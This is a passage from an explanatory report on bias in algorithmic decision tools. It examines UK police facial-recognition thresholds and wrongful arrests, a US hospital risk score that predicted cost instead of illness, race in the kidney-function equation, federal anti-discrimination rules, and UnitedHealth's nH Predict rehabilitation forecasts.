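It is less clear whether these are the rates at the threshold police use. The government's *Summary* gives only one result for the operational setting, that the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches. It also states that the software was more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Neither the *Summary* nor the laboratory's report names the police threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey,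 reports that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, refused to disclose it. In the table, the software found 97.4% of true matches at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so a setting that finds over 99% must be around 0.80 or lower. If police use 0.75, the false positive rate for Black people is 23.7%, more than four times the figure usually quoted.

Some of the comparisons between groups are also less certain than they appear. Wilding and Boffey reported that false positives were almost 100 times more frequent for Black women than for white women at certain settings, which matches the 9.9% and 0.1% the laboratory measured at 0.80. But there were so few white volunteers that the 0.1% probably represents a single wrong result, and one more would have roughly halved the ratio. The rate for Black women is unlikely to be below about 5%, even allowing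 for sampling error.

A false match in a face search harms someone in the database who looks like the person in the crime image, whereas in the COMPAS dispute a wrong flag harms the defendant who was scored. The National Physical Laboratory found that most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the image, so when a search for a Black woman returns a wrong candidate, it is usually another Black woman.

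The laboratory also estimated who would appear in these mistaken results if the people in the images had a similar demographic mix to the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top candidates, compared with about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. Asian men would make up 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and White men 29%, compared with 69%. The laboratory notes that who the police search for can affect the result more than bias in the software does.

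These estimates still assume a database with equal numbers from each group. If the national database has the same mix as the arrests, it holds about 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as the test did, and about 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. More photographs mean more chances of an accidental resemblance, so wrong candidates are probably more common in real searches than in the test at the same threshold. The gap between groups could also be narrower. The test is good evidence that the software has more trouble telling some people apart, but it cannot show how many people in each group real searches wrongly suggest.

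### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The laboratory's results suggest that a higher threshold would prevent many mistaken results and lose few correct identifications. Suppose police search for 1,000 Black women and 100 of them are in the database, a share invented for this example. At a threshold of 0.80, the software finds 99 of the 100 and returns wrong candidates in 89 of the other 900 searches. At 0.85, it finds 98 and returns wrong candidates in 11. The higher threshold loses one correct identification and prevents 78 mistaken results.

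Police chiefs had seen the evidence of bias by September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal documents, reported that the NPCC then ordered forces to use a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At today's volume of 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. Forces complained, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month. According to the documents, the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and sex but "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

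The police had a serious reason to object, because a missed match can leave a violent offender free. Identification also takes longer without the software, typically about fourteen days rather than minutes, according to the Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023). The police also argue that a wrong candidate is not yet an accusation. If an operator rejects the photograph after a few seconds, the person in it will never know about the search and will suffer no harm. On this view, a safety criterion should apply to the whole process, including human review, and a low threshold is acceptable because the reviewers will remove the mistakes.

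The 56% and 14% figures count every search that returned anybody, right or wrong, so the fall between them does not show how many useful leads the forces lost. If searches with crime images worked as well as those with the laboratory's images, most of the lost results would have been mistakes, since even a threshold of 0.90 kept 91.9% of the true matches. But crime images are often worse than the laboratory's, which were mostly clear photographs of volunteers from phones and cameras, with none from security cameras. A blurred image of the right person may score too low to pass a strict threshold, so forces could have lost many correct matches as well. The National Physical Laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their images.

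Scottish figures suggest that a possible match often doesn't identify the person police are looking for. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, about 2%. That total combines the Police National Database with a separate database of child abuse images, and Scottish police may search in different circumstances from forces elsewhere. Still, 2% is far below 56%, so the number of returned lists is a poor measure of what the police gained by lowering the threshold.

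Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". Public bodies in Britain have a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes, and the police knew that the lower threshold would increase the disparity. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, could have challenged the decision but did not know about it. It said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before and was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

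A higher threshold also creates a different inequality. At 0.90 the software produced no false positives for any group, but among volunteers who were in the database it found 97.9% of those who were Asian, 91.3% of those who were white and 86.9% of those who were Black (83.0% for Black men). This unfairness is less obvious than that of a wrong match because a missed match usually benefits the suspect, but it can leave a victim's case unsolved or make it harder for police to identify a missing person.

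The conflict over COMPAS followed from different base rates, and no improvement short of perfect prediction could remove it. Face searches have no comparable constraint that makes unequal error rates unavoidable. Better software can separate similar faces more reliably, which reduces both false matches and missed ones. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec's later versions had improved. Between 2018 and 2024, the company's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. The police were therefore setting a threshold for old software when newer software might have given them better options.

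New software does not guarantee equality either, because a system that makes very few mistakes overall can still make nearly all of them about the same groups of people. CaraComp cites a finding that the best-performing system in March 2025 produced false matches 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

### Whether human review catches wrong matches

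The police defence of the lower threshold depends on operators and investigators rejecting the extra wrong candidates. The laboratory tested the software without operators, so its results cannot show how often wrong candidates are rejected. According to Wilding and Boffey, the NPCC's documents in November 2025 recorded no force reporting a wrongful arrest after a search of the Police National Database. The checks may work, or forces may not recognise or report their mistakes. No one knows how many people police have questioned because of a wrong match.

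At the government's request, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined how forces use these searches, which police call retrospective facial recognition (RFR). It published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some investigators did not look for enough other evidence before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action.

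The inspectors also found problems before the review stage. Some users uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, which made a reliable match less likely. The inspectorate confirmed that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp adds that forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. Missing records also make it impossible to work out how often reviewers reject a wrong candidate.

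The police cannot treat human review as a guaranteed safeguard when some reviewers do not know what a result means. But these findings do not show that review usually fails, because "some investigators" could mean a few or many, and the inspectors described only a small number of cases in which over-reliance led to inappropriate action. The experiments on automation bias described earlier gave mixed results about how readily people defer to software. The inspectorate's evidence is more direct because it comes from the officers who use these searches.

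The data protection regulator reached similar conclusions after auditing five forces. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that it made 107 recommendations, including better training and clearer records. Forces complied less well when searching stored images than when using live cameras, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Police leaders accept the need for safeguards but see the searches as a success. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the NPCC, welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". A year earlier, the inspectorate had urged forces to make fuller use of these searches, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported.

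Even a careful comparison of photographs is only a limited check, because the software has already searched millions of faces for the ones that look most like the person in the image. A wrong candidate can therefore easily look convincing to the operator, and to a second officer who compares the same two photographs. A fingerprint or a phone's location is a better test because it does not depend on whether the two people look alike.

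### After a wrong match

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that when two officers came to his door, he assumed they wanted footage from his video doorbell. Facial recognition had mistaken him for somebody else, and the checks that should have followed did not prevent his arrest.

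Choudhury's lawyer, Gould (2026), cites the laboratory's results for people like his client in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. At the 0.80 threshold, the false positive rate was 5.3% for Asian men and zero for white men, and 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for the oldest group. Choudhury therefore belonged to two groups with a higher risk of a false match, but this does not prove that bias caused his arrest, since the software sometimes confuses people from every group. After the arrest, Liberty (2026), a British civil rights organisation, called for independent oversight, arguing that police who had lobbied to keep a biased system could not be left to supervise themselves.

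Live facial recognition cameras compare people walking past with a list of wanted people, and officers nearby can stop anyone who triggers an alert. The Metropolitan Police's cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime. He was not under arrest, but he says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. Wilding and Boffey reported in December 2025 that his legal case against the force was still in progress. According to Computer Weekly, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that enforces equality law, considers the force's use of live cameras unlawful and had by then obtained permission to intervene in a judicial review of it.

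Police have much less time to review a match from a live camera than one from a search of stored images. An investigator with a photograph can spend days checking where a suspect was before deciding whether to arrest them. An officer responding to a camera alert may have only moments to compare two faces, and anyone wrongly stopped then has to clear up the mistake. A false positive rate that a force could tolerate in a database search might therefore be too high for a live camera, even if both used the same software.

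The American case of Robert Williams led to rules about what police may do after a match. Detroit police arrested Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after facial recognition wrongly linked him to a theft of watches and a security contractor picked his photograph from a line-up. The contractor had seen the thief only on video. The line-up was weak confirmation of the match because the software had chosen Williams for his resemblance to the man in that video, and the contractor could easily make the same mistake.

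Under the 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition result, or only on a result followed by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they can put that person in a line-up. The city also agreed to train its officers and review earlier cases in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

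The Detroit settlement limits the damage each suggested match can do, whereas the British argument over thresholds is about how many wrong people the software suggests. If officers always found independent evidence before an arrest, a low threshold would mostly waste their time. Such evidence is already part of British guidance, but the inspectorate found that officers sometimes acted without enough of it. The people protected by Detroit's rules have a stronger means of enforcing them, because the rules are part of a legal settlement rather than internal guidance.

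The corroboration rule applies only in Detroit. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, where police treated candidate matches as probable cause, the legal justification that American police need for an arrest. A corroboration rule also does less for someone like Thompson, who was detained and released in the street. A more accurate camera or a stricter threshold might have prevented that stop.

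### The government's plan and the delayed replacement

On 4 November 2026 the British government announced that it would introduce a specific law on police facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out the plan. A new independent watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction to stop a force that seriously breaks the rules from using the technology. Police software will have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and the government will write a code of practice that all forces must follow.

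A week later the inspectorate warned that the law had not kept up with the technology and that forces found it hard to understand which safeguards they needed. The government's plan would address part of that complaint. But its proposed requirement that police use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in an area suits live cameras better than searches of custody photographs. In its announcement, the government does not mention who will choose the match threshold, whether forces must disclose it, or what evidence an officer will need after a match. The code of practice could settle these questions, and the law's protection for people like Choudhury will depend largely on what the code requires.

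The government also intends to replace the Cognitec software. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) has tested its successor, made by Idemia, with the same set of volunteer photographs. In December 2025 the government said the new software could run at settings with no significant demographic variation, and planned to test it in police work early in 2026. In the November 2026 announcement, the Home Office described the software as "without bias" and said forces could begin to adopt it in 2027.

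The earlier description is more precise, because the software's fairness still depends on the setting and on what counts as significant. Under the National Physical Laboratory's criteria, software can qualify as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, meaning that chance could reasonably explain them. With only 401 volunteers, a real difference may not be statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software had a false positive rate of 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, and the laboratory considered the variation too small to assess as significant. Over thousands of searches a month, a difference of that size could still put many more Black women on candidate lists. A larger test, with images from security cameras and a database closer in size and composition to the real one, would give the watchdog better grounds for approving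 a threshold. Until the replacement arrives, forces will keep using the Cognitec software, with a threshold that the Home Office refused to disclose in December 2025.

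## Choosing patients for extra care: predicting cost or predicting illness

Health systems in the United States run care-management programmes for patients with complex illnesses. These programmes provide a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments, which are meant to catch problems before they become emergencies. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to help decide who gets one. In 2019 researchers studying a widely used score found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The score was built to predict future medical costs, and it did so about equally well for both groups. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether cost was the right thing to predict.

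### Sicker patients with the same score

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) and could see what went into the score, what it predicted and what later happened to the patients. Outside researchers rarely get that much access to a commercial product. The article does not name the product, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro. Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, sells it to hospitals.

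The score uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict total medical spending in the next. It does not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw further information and considered whether to enrol them.

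The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so the researchers also compared blood tests and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The difference in blood sugar alone implied 30% higher mortality.

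The researchers used a simulation to estimate how this affected selection. They compared a white patient just above the 97th percentile with a Black patient just below it, swapped them if the white patient had fewer chronic conditions, and repeated this until the next pair were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure measures the size of the gap and does not forecast what a fairer score would achieve. The swaps relied on illness recorded during the year the score was meant to predict, which no model could have used in advance. They also replaced white patients only with Black ones, not with sicker white ones. When the researchers later built a model to predict illness, 26.7% of the patients it ranked highest were Black.

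### How an accurate prediction can rank need wrongly

The same data showed almost no racial gap in cost. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year, and care for white patients cost $4,995. Among the 5% with the highest scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore close to calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness. Calibration is the property that Northpointe relied on when it defended COMPAS.

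Both can be true. Suppose the programme has one place left for two patients, and each chronic condition costs $3,000 a year to treat fully.

| | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 5 |
| Cost of all the care needed | $12,000 | $15,000 |
| Share of that care received | All | Two-thirds |
| Predicted cost | $12,000 | $10,000 |
| Actual cost | $12,000 | $10,000 |

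The model predicts both patients' costs perfectly, but the healthier patient gets the place. A check of its cost predictions would find no errors. More data would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the sicker patient's low spending more precise. This can happen even if the model has no data on race, since last year's claims already reflect the missing care.

In the hospital's data, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was $1,144 between patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why insured Black patients might still get less care, including difficulty getting to appointments because of transport, work or childcare, distrust of the health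 system, and prejudice among doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

Cost is a proxy for illness, much as rearrest is a proxy for crime. But the failings of cost as a proxy are easier to check, because a hospital can compare patients' scores with their diagnoses and test results, even if those records are incomplete.

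### The case for predicting cost

UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was correct, and there are good reasons to predict cost. Insurance claims record it reliably, while illness has no single agreed measure, and sicker patients usually cost more. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer himself told Scientific American that spending is an efficient summary of a person's medical needs and that many datasets already include it.

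Cost also matters to the organisations that pay for the programmes, because many hospitals now have contracts with insurers under which they lose money if their patients cost too much. Optum was also following normal practice. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar algorithms. UnitedHealth added that its product used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care that doctors could then address.

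But the hospital was using the score to choose whom to help, not to plan its budget, and a buyer could easily take a high score to mean great need. Total cost is also an odd thing to predict for a payer who only wants to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Such a payer should therefore want to find patients whose emergency visits and hospital stays the programme could prevent.

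### Training the model on a different target

The researchers tested the alternatives by training three new models on the hospital's data. None used race, and they differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. The middle three columns show the share of all costs or conditions in the test data that those patients accounted for.

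| Model predicts | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it was trained to find, but the others did almost as well. The racial make-up of the selected group varied much more, with the share of Black patients nearly twice as high under the third model as under the first. A developer who compared only the models' accuracy could have considered all three reasonable and missed this difference.

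The avoidable-cost model found more of the spending that care management might prevent than the total-cost model did, so even a payer with no interest in fairness would have had a reason to switch to it. It also selected a group with about 50% more Black patients. Moving from avoidable cost to chronic conditions is a harder choice, because it means finding more illness but less preventable spending, and someone has to decide which of these the programme is for.

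Even a perfect prediction of illness might not identify the right patients for extra nursing, because the sickest people do not necessarily benefit most from it. Bail scores have the same limitation. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the neediest patients benefit most, but their study did not test that assumption.

Doctors' reviews did little to make up for the score's poorly chosen target. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The researchers estimated that enrolment based on the score alone would have produced 18.3%, a difference that chance could explain. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted conditions at each level of the score, the share would have been 26.9%. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors that the researchers could not observe may explain some of the shortfall.

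### What the maker and regulators did

The researchers contacted the maker after finishing their analysis, and the maker repeated the study on its own data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, without adding race or changing the rest of the method.

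PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reported that Optum was working with the researchers to correct the problem. They hoped to include the improvements in a future version, so the 84% comes from an experiment, not from a product that hospitals were using.

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. The letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". The regulators treated this as disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than others, and predicting cost accurately did not resolve their objection.

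The state later used similar reasoning in guidance for insurers. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes a July 2024 memo that requires insurers to test AI systems and outside data for unfair discrimination, and to look for a less biased alternative if one group is disproportionately affected. The memo applies to pricing and to decisions about whom to insure, so it would not cover a hospital choosing patients for extra care.

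The study described cost prediction as the usual approach across the industry, which gave other companies reason to check their own products. Milliman, a consulting firm, tested its own risk models in 2020 using the study's definition of bias.

Researchers have since used the case to develop better audits. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested AEquity, a method that compares possible targets to find which would disadvantage a group. It needed records for only 1,024 patients, so a hospital might be able to use it before paying for a full model. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) re-examined how well the care-management score predicts illness and looked for smaller groups of patients for whom it is wrong. An average for all Black or all white patients can hide such groups. That audit used synthetic data,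 which are artificial records that imitate real ones. Neither study tested the scores that hospitals use today, so neither shows whether a particular hospital still has a bad target.

### The kidney equation and race as an input

Impact Pro produced a racial gap without using race, and adding race would probably have changed little. Black patients cost only 3% to 4% more than white patients with the same score, so including race would have raised their predicted costs by about that much. The standard American equation for kidney function included race until 2021, and critics said it also made Black patients seem healthier than they were.

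Kidneys filter a waste product called creatinine from the blood. The filtration rate is hard to measure directly, so doctors estimate it with a statistical formula that uses a blood test for creatinine and facts such as age and sex. A lower estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) means worse kidney function. According to HCPLive (2026), laboratories used to report two values, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, because studies had found higher creatinine levels in people who identified as Black. ConsultantLive reports that the adjustment made a Black patient's eGFR about 16% to 18% higher.

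That could delay a transplant, because patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney when their eGFR is 20 or below. A white patient whose eGFR is 18 without any adjustment for race can start right away. For a Black patient with the same unadjusted figure, the old equation gives a result of about 21, so waiting time does not start until the unadjusted figure falls to about 17. The delay mattered because kidneys are scarce. According to Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, the average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor in 2021 was five years, and more than half of the candidates on the list were expected to die or leave it before getting a transplant.

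In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function (eGFR) that uses creatinine, age and sex but not race. From 27 July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national transplant waiting list, banned formulas that included race. According to SRTR, the national registry of transplant patients, OPTN introduced a policy on 5 January 2023 to restore lost waiting time. A transplant programme must document that a Black candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the old equation and would have been 20 or below without race. The candidate's waiting time then starts from the date of that result.

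Good Morning America reported that the start date for a candidate named Evans moved from April 2019 to 2015. A June 2025 OPTN notice requires programmes to assess everyone on their lists, so candidates do not have to discover the policy themselves. But the correction depends on old test results. Someone who saw doctors less often may have no result from the date when they would first have qualified, so the policy could miss some of the people who had the worst access to care.

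Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the latest evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026, using data on 181,314 kidney transplant candidates, according to HealthDay (2026). epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) reports that more than 21,000 candidates were credited with extra waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025, a median of 1.7 years, and that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates.

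The researchers could not assign the policy at random, so other changes at the time may explain part of that increase. They describe the increase as short-term, and ConsultantLive reports that transplant rates are now declining. A single correction should produce a temporary rise, because the candidates who moved furthest up the list would tend to get their transplants first. Restoring waiting time changes who gets kidneys without increasing the supply, so some other candidates must have waited longer.

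### Arguments for and against removing race

Critics object that race-based formulas treat a social category as a biological fact, which can lead doctors to base care on race instead of the patient's actual condition. An adjustment based on a group average will also be wrong for many of the group's members. A Black patient whose creatinine is not naturally higher gets an eGFR that is too high, which could delay a transplant if the eGFR is close to 20.

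Coots and colleagues argue that the old equation was still more accurate on average. It included race so that estimates would match measured kidney function in both Black and other patients. Formulas that simply drop race tend to underestimate Black patients' kidney function, so these patients seem sicker than they are and could be misdiagnosed or treated unnecessarily. Coots and colleagues think policymakers who want to give more kidneys to Black transplant candidates should decide that openly rather than use a less accurate estimate to do it.

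If they are right, some of the restored waiting time gave higher priority to people whose kidneys were working better than the new figure indicates, rather than correcting a measurement error. One could still defend that as a remedy for the other disadvantages Black patients face in getting a transplant, but not as a correction for a faulty equation. A better measurement could resolve much of the disagreement. Adding a blood test for cystatin C, another substance the kidneys filter, allows an equation without race to be approximately calibrated for both groups.

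Removing race from a risk equation does not always bring Black patients more care. Coots and colleagues describe a newer set of equations for heart disease risk that leaves out race and includes a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. Under the newer equations, about 17 million fewer American adults would be eligible for drugs to lower cholesterol or blood pressure, and a larger share of Black adults than white adults would lose eligibility. The change may still be an improvement, because the older equations overestimated risk for every racial group.

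Removing race can also have little practical effect, even when it makes a model clearly less accurate. Coots and colleagues built two simple models of diabetes risk, one with race and one without. The model without race underestimated risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for white patients. Yet 94% of people got the same screening advice from both models, and most of the rest were so close to the threshold that screening would make little difference to them. Using race increased the estimated overall benefit of screening by only 0.2%.

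Missing a diabetes blood test does little harm to someone near the screening cut-off, because the test was barely worthwhile for them. Small errors near the threshold for the kidney waiting list can do more harm, because a patient with an eGFR slightly above 20 loses waiting time, and with it a place in the queue for a scarce organ. Whether race belongs in a formula therefore depends on how the result is used as well as on how accurate it is.

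### The federal rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the main American health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explicitly applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools" in provision 92.210. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that this covers software as well as paper flowcharts, including tools that determine who is eligible for certain care. The provision would seem to cover a score for choosing care-management patients and the kidney equation.

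Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and other organisations under the rule have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The old kidney equation is easy to identify because race is on its list of inputs. Impact Pro's score would also count because it uses age and sex, but reviewing those inputs would not reveal the racial gap, which came from the choice of target. The general ban on discrimination still applies to tools that leave race out, but to detect a problem like Impact Pro's, a hospital has to compare scores with patients' actual health.

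The provision on tools remains in force. On 22 October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that defined sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS confirmed on 1 June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination by race, colour, national origin, age and disability, and the parts on sex that the court left intact.

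It is less certain how actively HHS will enforce them against biased tools. In its June statement, HHS promised robust enforcement of civil rights laws but did not mention decision tools. Before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology had warned that HHS's intentions were unclear because the department's priorities had changed, it had removed online guidance on the rule, and it was being reorganised. Patients can complain to HHS's Office for Civil Rights, but those who miss out on care management may never learn that a score was involved. Transplant programmes, by contrast, must tell candidates the outcome of a request to restore their waiting time.

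## Ending insurance cover for elderly patients' rehabilitation: what counts as a wrong denial

Medicare is the American government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Members can get it directly from the government (traditional Medicare) or through a private insurer (Medicare Advantage). In November 2023 the families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest insurer. They alleged that the company used a forecasting system called nH Predict to stop paying for elderly patients' rehabilitation too early, and that the system had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies that the system decides who gets cover. The well-known 90% figure does not measure how often the system is wrong.

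### How Medicare Advantage pays for recovery

The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps more money when members use less care. The plans must cover what traditional Medicare covers, but they check much more often whether care is necessary. One such check is prior authorization, which requires a doctor or hospital to get the insurer's approval before treatment starts. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023, almost two per member, while traditional Medicare made fewer than 400,000, about one for every hundred members.

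Post-acute care is care after a serious illness or injury, usually following a hospital stay. Some patients go to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or therapy, some to a rehabilitation hospital for more intensive treatment, and some get help at home. Insurers review this care while patients are still receiving it. If an insurer ends cover before a patient's doctor thinks they are ready to leave, the patient has to go home or pay the bill. Patients who pay can recover the money if they win an appeal months later, but those who went home will still have missed therapy.

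### What nH Predict does

naviHealth, which developed nH Predict, has reviewed post-acute care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans since July 2019. UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020 for about $2.5 billion. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of about six million earlier patients. It then predicts how long the patient will stay, when they will go home, how much function they will regain, how much therapy they will get and how likely they are to return to hospital.

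In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company described how its staff use the forecast in skilled nursing facilities:

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the forecast to plan the patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment.
2. The coordinator also uses it to help choose the date of the next review.
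3. On that date the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician.
4. The medical director compares the records with Medicare's rules and decides whether to end cover.

Coordinators can approve care but cannot deny it. naviHealth has about 2,000 of them and about 122 medical directors.

A forecast based on similar patients can be right on average and still be badly wrong for one of them. Suppose five similar patients stayed for 10, 12, 15, 18 and 35 days. The average is 18 days, but stopping payment on day 18 would send the last patient home about halfway through the stay. The data may also reflect past decisions to stop payment. If an earlier patient left because an insurer stopped paying, the short stay could make such patients appear to recover quickly. Length of stay would then be a poor proxy for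 need, just as cost was in the care-management score.

### Gene Lokken and the other plaintiffs

The complaint gives this account of the lead plaintiff. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fell at home in May 2022 and fractured his leg and ankle. He entered a nursing facility as a hospice resident, very weak and in constant pain. After a month without physical activity he began to improve, and on 24 June his orthopaedic doctor allowed him to start physical therapy in a removable boot.

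UnitedHealth paid for Lokken's care from 1 July to 20 July. It then ended cover, saying that "More inpatient days at the skilled nursing facility are not medically necessary." Lokken had been in therapy for about two and a half weeks, and his therapist's notes still recorded muscle paralysis or weakness. UnitedHealth rejected his family's appeal, saying he had no acute medical problems, could feed himself and needed little help with washing and grooming. The family paid between $12,000 and $14,000 a month, roughly $150,000 in total, until he died in the facility in July 2023.

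The complaint's account of Lokken's care does not include the nH Predict forecast for him, so we cannot tell from it whether his cover ended on the date the system predicted. It also does not show what the medical director read before denying further care. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth never reviewed the therapist's records.

Other plaintiffs describe more immediate harm. Carol Clemens went home in January 2024 after UnitedHealth stopped paying for her stay. She fell three days later and went to the emergency room with a brain bleed three days after that. Glennette Kell had metal pins in her leg and could not walk when UnitedHealth first ended her cover. An outside reviewer ruled in her favor on appeal, but UnitedHealth had sent a second denial the day before. She lost her next appeal and paid about $10,000 herself.

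### Does the forecast decide who loses cover?

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict replaces doctors, and that UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the tool's forecasts. UnitedHealth told The Minnesota Star Tribune that the lawsuit rests on "unfounded allegations" (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). The company says that doctors make the decisions, and stated in its 2026 filing that only medical directors deny care and that they don't rely on the forecast to do so.

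The best public evidence of pressure on staff is a target naviHealth set for 2023. STAT, a health news site, obtained internal documents showing that the company wanted to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days nH Predict had forecast, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could let one patient stay longer by discharging another sooner. Either way, a manager who enforced the target would be treating the forecast as a goal, which is hard to reconcile with using it only to plan discharges. However, the target does not show that the medical directors saw or followed the forecasts.

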